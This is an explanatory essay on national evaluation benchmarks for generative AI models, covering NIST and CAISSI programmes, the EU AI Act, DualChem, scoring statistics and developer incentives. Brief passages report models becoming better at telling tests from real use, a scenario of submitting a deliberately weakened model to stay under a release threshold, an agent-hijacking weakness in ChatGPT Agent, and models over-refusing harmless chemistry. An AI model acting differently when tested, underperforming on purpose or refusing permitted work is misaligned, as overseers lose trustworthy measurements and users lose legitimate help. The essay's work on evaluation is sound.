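# Government evaluation benchmarks for generative AI models: what a national standard could and could not achieve

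## What a government benchmark is and how it could affect a model

A government evaluation benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a state body writes, commissions or adopts to measure a generative AI model, a program that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Testers give every model the same tasks and apply the same scoring rule so that they can compare the results. Companies and universities wrote most of the early benchmarks, and developers still quote scores on them when they release a new model. Governments started later, but the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China, Singapore and several others now test models themselves or publish rules on how to test them. Some proposals would use the scores to decide what public agencies buy, what developers may release and even what they may train.

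A benchmark score can affect a model only by changing what people do, mainly the people who train models. This section therefore starts with how those people work.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, pictures and other material. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples. A text model learns to predict what comes next, and so picks up patterns that let it process new input. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not yet behave much like an assistant.

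Post-training adjusts that behaviour. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring signal rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the signal comes from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so tests already influenced training before any government wrote one.

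The public rarely uses a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A developer may add a filter that blocks harmful requests, and may keep changing the product after release. A tester therefore has to decide whether to score the model or the system. The scores can differ because a model on its own may answer a question that the system's filter would have blocked.

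### One item and its score

A benchmark consists of items, each a single question or task. Bengio and colleagues print a riddle that can serve as one. It describes something that looks dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The expected answer is a coffee bean. One model answered that it was a sugar cube and explained how that fit every clue. Another model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both as poor fits, and chose the coffee bean.

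The simplest scoring rule gives one point for "coffee bean" and nothing for any other reply. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items, so a model with 420 right answers out of 600 scores 70%. Because a model may answer the same question differently if asked again, testers often run several attempts, or trials, at each item and average the scores. Multiple-choice items are easy to score this way. An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer, so testers have to write a rubric and give it to a human judge or, increasingly, to another model.

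Much can go wrong even with an item as small as this riddle. The software around the model during a test, called the harness, sets the wording of the prompt, the tools, the memory and the number of retries, and changing any of them can change the score. The riddle and its answer may also have been in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the term also covers close copies of test items. A right answer may then mean only that the model has seen the question before. This riddle would now make a poor test item because a widely read report prints it with its solution. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose items developers never see.

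A government might call the result of a hundred such riddles a reasoning score, but a model could do well through wide reading or by knowing many old riddles. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. The government would have to argue that its test has this validity, because calculating a score doesn't establish it.

### Three things called a national standard

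People use "national standard" for three different arrangements, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

A standard of method describes how to test but does not supply a test. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft of one, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. Two laboratories could both follow such practices and still publish scores that nobody can compare, because they used different benchmarks.

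A shared test also supplies the items, or at least the place where everyone runs them. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes one such programme, launched in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them on private data and posts the results on a public leaderboard, with no pass mark. The programme opened with results from one model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, which differ from what most people ask of a chatbot.

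A test with a pass mark divides models or services into those that meet the standard and those that don't. China has set such a pass mark. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets the rates at which a generative AI service must refuse unsafe sample questions and answer harmless ones, with effect from 1 November 2025.

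A standard of method leaves developers free to pick a benchmark on which their model scores well. A shared test removes that freedom, but makes every comparison depend on one body's choice of items. A pass mark turns the score into a decision, and gives developers the strongest reason to train for the test. NIST is the body most likely to set a single national test for AI in the United States, but its publications lean towards method. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST wrote that it did not believe a "single and meaningful" evaluation could measure all of AI, and that even with great effort it could not address each application and setting individually. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, accordingly offers organisations a four-stage procedure for building their own tests.

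### Who does the testing

In the United States the main body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. The new name matches President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported the order's effects on another agency in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The centre tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had carried out more than 40 evaluations in total. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, which helps the centre find out what the underlying model can do but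 shows much less about the version the public will use.

The centre's position is currently weak. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that in June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Internal testing continued. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

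The UK AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models and maintains Inspect, software for running evaluations that includes many public benchmarks. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Under the accompanying code of practice, evaluations must be internally valid, hold outside the test conditions, and give the same result when repeated.

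The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates generative AI services offered to the public, while a separate standards committee, TC260, drafts the technical documents behind the rules. TC260 is also building a wider system of AI security standards, according to *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Singapore has an AI Safety Institute, and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

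Several of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network is trying to agree on methods without China, the one large state with a pass mark.

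### From a test to a model's behaviour

These efforts are meant to produce evidence that does not come from the seller. NIST wants AITE to be a "neutral 3rd party" that measures every model on the same data with the same metrics. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said in May that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guide for outside evaluators, says that "we need shared ways to understand these systems" if people are to trust and adopt them.

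The concern is that developers will train for any test they know about. Scale AI, a company that makes evaluations, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. He argued that governments should therefore have their own tests and withhold the data, though Scale has a commercial interest in building such tests. Withholding the data stops a model from memorising the answers, but it does less to stop a developer who knows the subject and style of the questions from writing a few thousand similar ones for training. The international network's guide warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as on its contents, can raise a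 score.

A national standard could improve models through five steps: a test, a score, a consequence, a change in training, and a change in the model's behaviour in use. A different claim has to hold at each step for this to work. DualChem can illustrate all five, although no law attaches consequences to its results.

1. The test has to represent the quality that the government cares about. Six hundred questions stand in for everything a novice might ask a model about chemistry, including questions that nobody on the project thought of.

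2. The score has to reflect the model, and not the harness, luck or an earlier sight of the items. Officials also need to know which direction is good. Scale ran about 30 leading models, which generally got half the questions right, with the best at roughly 67%. A higher figure means a more useful assistant for a chemistry student and also, potentially, for someone making a weapon.

3. The consequence has to matter to the developer and has to follow from the score. It might be a contract, permission to release, or bad publicity. American testing is thin here. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and a score that nobody outside government sees cannot guide a private buyer.

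4. The change in training has to improve the quality itself and not just the score. Scale found that models which recognised a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases, and that their willingness to answer did not track the balance of risk and benefit. Suppose a rule demanded better. A developer could teach its model to weigh that balance, or could teach it to refuse anything that resembles a DualChem question, and the two might look much alike on the test.

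5. The behaviour in use has to show the same improvement, in the finished product, in other languages, over long tasks, and when the model has no sign that anyone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real conditions, and report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two. NIST is cautious about its own programme on a related point: NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* advise readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

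Some uses of a test depend on only some of the five claims. An agency choosing between two products can rely on a sound test and a sound score, provided that the product it buys performs as the tested version did. It does not need to change how developers train their models. A standard meant to make models safer or more reliable needs all five claims, and steps that strengthen one can weaken another. Heavier consequences give developers more reason to respond, but also more reason to focus on raising the score instead of making the model safer or more reliable. Keeping the questions secret helps keep them out of training, but it also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are sensible and the answer key is right.

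## How a government test is written, kept and scored

A government can write a test and calculate the scores itself, however developers respond. NIST gave advice on both in AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which are tests that software runs and marks. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still relied on the draft when it wrote its own guide in July. That guide covers using existing tests, not building new ones.

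### Naming the quality

The international network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose any questions. They should then precisely define the quality they want to measure, list what the definition leaves out, and measure each part of the quality separately. Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) that NIST, in its draft, also asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the quality directly or is only a proxy for it.

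Scale AI and CAISSI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, in October 2026. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how models handle dual-use questions and how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A set of questions can show fairly directly how often a model is right, but to measure uplift, researchers would have to give some novices the model and others only an internet search, then compare what the two groups managed to do. The international network treats such studies as a separate kind of evaluation. A high DualChem score is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice may be unable to carry out a correct answer or may have been able to find it in a textbook.

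According to Smith's account of the NIST draft, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for subjective, dynamic or human-in-the-loop evaluations. Software can check a calculation more easily than it can judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful. A question about current tax rates goes out of date. A hospital that wants to know whether a model helps its doctors make better decisions has to observe the doctors using it.

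Governments can also use people to test AI systems. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model testing with red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and with field testing. It collected judgements from expert annotators and impressions from the human testers. This approach covers more of what happens in use, but it is hard to repeat for every new model because people are slower and more expensive than software.

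Automating the marking can also distort the choice of what to measure. The international network warns that it pushes evaluators towards qualities a machine can score. A ministry that wants to know whether a model gives good advice on welfare benefits might instead test whether the model knows the income thresholds, because each threshold has one right answer.

### Writing and checking the items

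The government chose the subject of DualChem. Experts then curated its 600 questions, which cover areas including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale told FedScoop that earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Sehwag gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce something good or bad. The first benchmark appeared about twenty months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

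Expert review does not catch every mistake. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the effects of marking errors that its researchers found in τ-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents. The researchers had asked agents how confident they were in their work and compared the answers with the results. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident. On a set of tasks with the known errors removed, almost every agent scored better at predicting success and failure. The researchers concluded that faulty items can distort such measures more than they distort accuracy.

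Wrong keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 99% has matched at least 40 of the wrong keys, which suggests that it has been exposed to the key or learned the same mistakes from elsewhere. An official who compared only the total scores would rank this model above the one that answered every question correctly.

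Statistics can help find bad items once enough models have taken the test. An item is suspect if weak models tend to get it right and strong models tend to get it wrong, or if it turns out far harder than its writer expected. *New Report*, a summary from NIST, describes how the agency used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Someone still has to read the suspect questions to find out why.

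Good items also become less useful over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that relates each answer to the item's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer useful for telling models apart. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, and an average over all the tasks would make those gains look smaller.

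Evaluators can be slow to retire a worn-out test. By 2023, *RealToxicityPrompts*, a test for offensive output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use after 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). A national test therefore needs a permanent staff to replace items. When items are replaced, however, a model's score may rise only because the new questions are easier. Testing bodies usually deal with this by keeping some old items in each new edition, but those items then have more time to leak.

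Upkeep gets less attention than design. Stanford HAI's December 2024 policy brief, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark*, reports a review of 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, in which most benchmarks did best on design and worst on implementation.

### Deciding who may see the items

Outside organisations can supply the private data for NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). They offer a dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on their data. On its AITE page, NIST promises to treat both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

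The first tests are for models that take text and images and reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes all three:

- One concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Physicists now tune these devices largely by intuition and trial and error, and the test covers a basic skill that automatic tuning would need. It has 641 trials.
- Another uses images of human genome data. People have to check genetic variants by hand to build the reference data that laboratories rely on, and the test covers a basic part of that work. It has 10,000 trials.
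- The last asks models to recognise public safety events in images, because people struggle to watch many camera feeds at once. It has 3,000 trials.

So far AITE offers little to compare. The overview lists only one model, the open-source "Example Model 1" from autumn 2025. In its road map, NIST (2026) says it will accept very few further tests and models in the first phase, but hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually. Voluntary entry may also skew the results, because NIST publishes every submitted system's score with the name of the organisation behind it, which gives a developer with a weak model a good reason not to enter.

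Secrecy helps keep questions out of training data. Writers of public tests have a weaker defence: they can place a unique sequence of characters, called a canary string, in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. NIST's draft recommends canary strings, according to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026). They help detect contamination after it has happened, but not when someone has copied a question to a website without the string.

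The case for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes that a test's owner has missed. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and five other institutions argue that evaluators should publish the items, the test conditions, the models' answers and the score on each answer. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. They argue that total scores do not explain why models improve. For example, newer models score well on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning that its makers designed to be harder than the original MMLU, but the totals do not show whether the models became more capable or had seen the questions. The researchers accept that publication risks contamination, but consider this manageable compared with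 the harm from decisions based on poorly checked tests.

That comparison is more convincing for a research benchmark than for a national test. If a score decides who wins a contract, developers have much more reason to train on the questions, and some already train for public tests that have no legal consequences. But errors in a national test also do more damage, and if the test is secret, only its owner can find them.

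A testing body could get some of the benefits of both publishing its questions and keeping them secret. It could publish its definition of the quality being measured, a few sample questions and statistics on the difficulty of the rest. It could let outside experts inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. When it retires questions, it could publish them with every model's answers so that anyone could check old scores. It would then need a steady supply of new questions to replace them. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer the text of the questions, though not the answers.

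### Fixing the harness

NIST's draft lists four principles for designing an evaluation protocol, which covers the harness and the scoring. Princeton University gives them as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These principles often conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simple, but the prompt may suit one model much better than another. A tester who looks for the best prompt for each model learns more about what the models can do, but spends more and tests them under conditions that an ordinary user may never reproduce.

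The international network resolves part of this by separating how a model produces its answers from how the tester marks them. Marking should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do at its best. A security agency would probably want to know the most a model could do for a determined attacker. A department buying software for its staff would learn more from ordinary prompts.

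The amount of computation can change the ranking too. A model may solve more tasks if it can write longer reasoning or make more attempts, so a generous limit can favour a developer whose model is expensive to run. DCOD gives an example from NIST's evaluation protocols, a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output for an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. DCOD also reports that NIST wants testers to record the reasoning effort and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

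Internet access is another setting with large effects. Many jobs allow it, so removing it makes a test less realistic. But a model with a search tool may find the answers to a public benchmark online. Smith reports that NIST considers the decision whether to allow access particularly consequential for that reason.

How a question names a chemical can affect whether a model refuses to answer. SynthRefusal, a test in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) from the research laboratory onepot AI, asks models how to synthesise various substances and records which requests they refuse. The results depended strongly on the model and the type of substance, and also on the reasoning effort and how the question represented the molecule. Chemists can write the same molecule as a systematic name or as a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that encodes its structure. A government that tested with only one notation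 and one effort setting could publish a refusal rate that would not hold for others.

Testers can also fool themselves while adjusting a harness. If they try fifty prompts and report the best result, part of that result is luck. They can avoid this by using one set of items to choose the prompt and another to score the model. The international network asks testers to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

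### Turning answers into a score

Once the answers are in, the tester has to decide how much each kind of mistake should count. AITE uses a different measure for each of its three tests. The quantum dot test uses mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the model's numbers and the correct ones, so that missing by two units counts four times as much as missing by one. The genome test uses an average error rate. The public safety test uses a detection cost function, which in its usual form is:

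cost = (cost of a miss × share of events missed × how common events are) + (cost of a false alarm × share of non-events flagged × how common non-events are)

Someone has to decide whether missing a fire is ten or a hundred times as bad as sending a crew to a false alarm. That choice could change which model ranks first, even if the models' answers stay the same.

Marking longer answers adds another source of error. When a language model does the marking, the international network advises testers to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose a marker accepts one wrong answer in ten and never rejects a right one. A model that is right half the time will score 55% and one that is right 90% of the time will score 91%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 36.

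A single total score can hide differences that matter for the decision. *ChemInsight* (2026), a set of chemistry questions in linked steps, has two scores for this reason. The scope score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, while the depth score reflects how far it gets through a multi-step problem. A model that misses early steps but answers some later ones correctly could match another model on scope and do worse on depth.

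DualChem's accuracy figures have a similar limitation. Scale told FedScoop that models differed significantly from experts on how serious a dual-use question was. The figures also leave out Scale's finding that models did not weigh risk against benefit in deciding whether to answer. This is a company's account of its own test, but *onepot-Bench 0* gives it some independent support, since many models in SynthRefusal either refused a wide range of harmless chemistry or answered questions about controlled substances. A useful test has to include both harmless and dangerous requests and report the two rates separately, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on dangerous requests.

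### Reporting uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones, another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such differences, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. By the same formula, the top DualChem score of 67% on 600 questions has a margin of about 3.8 points.

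The formula assumes that every item provides new information. Similar items provide less, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. *ChemInsight* has 203 questions in 50 bundles, each containing related questions that get progressively harder. Statisticians correct for such groups by multiplying the variance, the square of the standard error, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of items in a group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical).

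If the 1,000 items come in groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples, the margin grows from 1.9 to 3.2 points, and the test is only as informative as 333 unrelated items. If a model always gets the items in a group all right or all wrong, the margin is 4.2 points and the test is equivalent to 200 unrelated items. Assuming a ρ of 0.5 again, ChemInsight's 203 questions would be equivalent to about 80. A government that lengthened a test by using a model to write variations on existing questions would gain much less precision than if it added the same number of unrelated questions.

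All these margins concern a wider population of questions, but an official may want to know only how the model does on the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

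This difference changes the margin of error. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy would have no sampling error, because a model that got 900 of these 1,000 questions right would do so every time. Models do vary between attempts, so benchmark accuracy has some uncertainty, which repeated trials reduce. Generalised accuracy has that uncertainty too, plus uncertainty from the choice of test questions, which repeated trials cannot remove.

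The table shows the margins for a 90% score on 1,000 unrelated items if two thirds of the variance comes from differences between items and one third from the model's inconsistent answers to the same item. These shares are illustrative.

| What the score is meant to describe | One attempt per item | Ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 items (benchmark accuracy) | ±1.1 points | ±0.3 points |
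| All similar items (generalised accuracy) | ±1.9 points | ±1.6 points |

Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test even when the evidence is too weak to show that one is better at that kind of question. NIST found that this could happen with pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. A buyer usually cares about generalised accuracy, because its staff will ask new questions.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard statistical tool that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If average difficulty is set at 0, an AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering an average item correctly and a 50% chance on an item with a difficulty of 2. The method treats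 the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the AI models' answers.

This method uses information that is lost in a simple average. If most AI models fail a question, another model's failure on it is weak evidence about that model's ability. In tests on simulated data and on 22 AI models across three benchmarks, Keller and colleagues obtained correct estimates of generalised accuracy with less uncertainty than simpler methods gave. The gain depends on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, and NIST claims the advantage only for statistical models that fit the data properly.

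The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compared two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, the models did much better on some questions than on others but tended to give consistent results on any one question. Their results varied less between logic questions, but they were more likely to succeed on one attempt at a question and fail on the next. A developer could look for the kinds of table problem that cause trouble. Someone relying on the models' logic answers would have more reason to ask the same question several times.

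No statistical model can make up for a poor choice of items. Experts selected DualChem's questions instead of drawing them at random, and a margin calculated from the results cannot show what they overlooked. The margin also excludes errors from wrong answer keys, leaked questions and an unsuitable harness, and adding more items of the same kind does not reduce them. A test with 100,000 unrelated items would have a sampling margin of about 0.2 points at a score of 90%, but its size would not reduce a ten-point loss caused by a badly worded prompt.

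## How a test score can change what developers do

A developer whose model does badly on a government test can repair the fault, train for the test, delay the release or ignore the result. Its choice depends largely on what the government does with the score. The government can publish the result, use it to decide what to buy, require testing and reporting by law, or control release. Publication and purchasing influence developers through their customers, and legal requirements do so through penalties. Control over release influences them mainly through delay, because a rival can sell a newer model while they wait.

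### Publishing the result

A published test score has consequences for a developer only when other people act on it. Buyers may choose a different product, or a competitor may quote the result in its advertising. They will do so only if they know whose model got the score, care about the quality tested, and see a gap larger than the margin of error. NIST names the organisation behind each result in its AI Technology Evaluation, but the programme grades models only in select areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Those results would sway few people who are choosing a chatbot.

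Testers can also report privately to the developer, which may be more useful because they can describe exactly how the model failed. CAISI said in May 2026 that its testing agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", but gave no example. OpenAI had described one in September 2025, after CAISI staff found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. This is good evidence that government testing can change a product, although it comes from the company. But OpenAI was responding to a precise description of the fault, and a low score alone would have given its engineers much less information.

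The centre completed its 40-odd evaluations under agreements of this kind, and some covered unreleased models. Experts from other agencies may take part, so officials can learn of weaknesses that the public never hears about. Public pressure has had little influence since the centre stopped publishing its assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and funding.

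### Buying according to the score

An agency can set a minimum score for bidders or give extra credit for a higher one. Suppose a better score would raise a developer's chance of winning a $50 million contract from 30% to 40%. The improvement would be worth $5 million on average, before the cost of fulfilling the contract. That might pay for a better filter or a special government version, but it is probably too little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue to change how it trains its main model. The company would have more reason to do so if many other buyers adopted the same test.

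A model slightly below a required minimum score can also pass by luck. If an agency requires 70% on 1,000 unrelated questions, a model that would answer 69% of all such questions correctly has about a one in four chance of passing. A developer allowed to submit three slightly different versions of that model, each tested on fresh questions, has a nearly 60% chance that at least one will pass, even if none is better than the others. An agency that wants developers to improve their models therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

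The United States has started to connect testing with purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI tools. Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI had agreed in March to supply measurement frameworks, guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Agencies could then test models on their own work, which would tell them more than a general benchmark. But the agreement only describes plans, and does not show that an agency has rejected a product because of its score or that a developer has changed one to win a contract.

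Many purchasing rules have little to do with performance. In June 2026, the GSA was considering privacy and security standards for companies whose models process government information, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from government devices. A Chinese developer could train its model to score higher on a benchmark, but the ban would still apply because it is based on the developer's nationality.

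### A duty to test and report

The EU requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models but sets no pass mark. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetical steps.

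These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model, then test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than most single government contracts would earn it.

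The code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the law. Its signatories agree to give their evaluators adequate time, computing power and access to the model, and to test as hard as a realistic attacker would, because a model that refuses a simple harmful request may answer a more skilful one. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

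The code has each developer set its own acceptable levels of risk and explain them to the Commission's AI Office. This lets a developer choose tests on which its model looks good, so the office needs enough expertise to object. But it also gives developers less reason to train on one known set of questions, because a good score on that set does not determine whether they have complied. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether they change how companies train models.

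American companies have accepted a looser commitment. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors, and they have since agreed to do so by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or testing method. In a wire story published in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government tests would play if companies hired their own evaluators.

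### Early access and control over release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model whose measured abilities were sufficiently advanced would count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The benchmark therefore selects models for closer examination but does not itself approve or reject them.

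The developer stands to lose mostly time. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials may ask more probing questions about a model's design and training data. In return, defence and civilian agencies may give the developer closer help with security.

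If scoring above a threshold can delay a model's release, a developer in a hurry has a reason to want a low score. It could leave some cybersecurity material out of training, which might make the model less dangerous but also less useful to people who defend computer systems. It could also submit a version deliberately made to perform badly. Another developer might welcome a high score as proof that its model is powerful. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to aim just below it, but also prevents an honest developer from working out how much its model would have to change.

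The government finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline. A White House official confirmed this and announced a meeting with industry, but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House chose not to release the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

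In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the AI review framework to be published, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has seen the rules can plan its testing and release around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models.

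The clearest evidence that the US government can change a model's release predates the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out the sequence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad release.

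The Center for American Progress is a liberal advocacy group, and Conner wrote both its article and the October piece. But OpenAI's own statements support the main point about GPT-5.6. The government's request limited access to the model for nearly two weeks. Nobody has shown that a test score led to the request, or to the controls on Anthropic.

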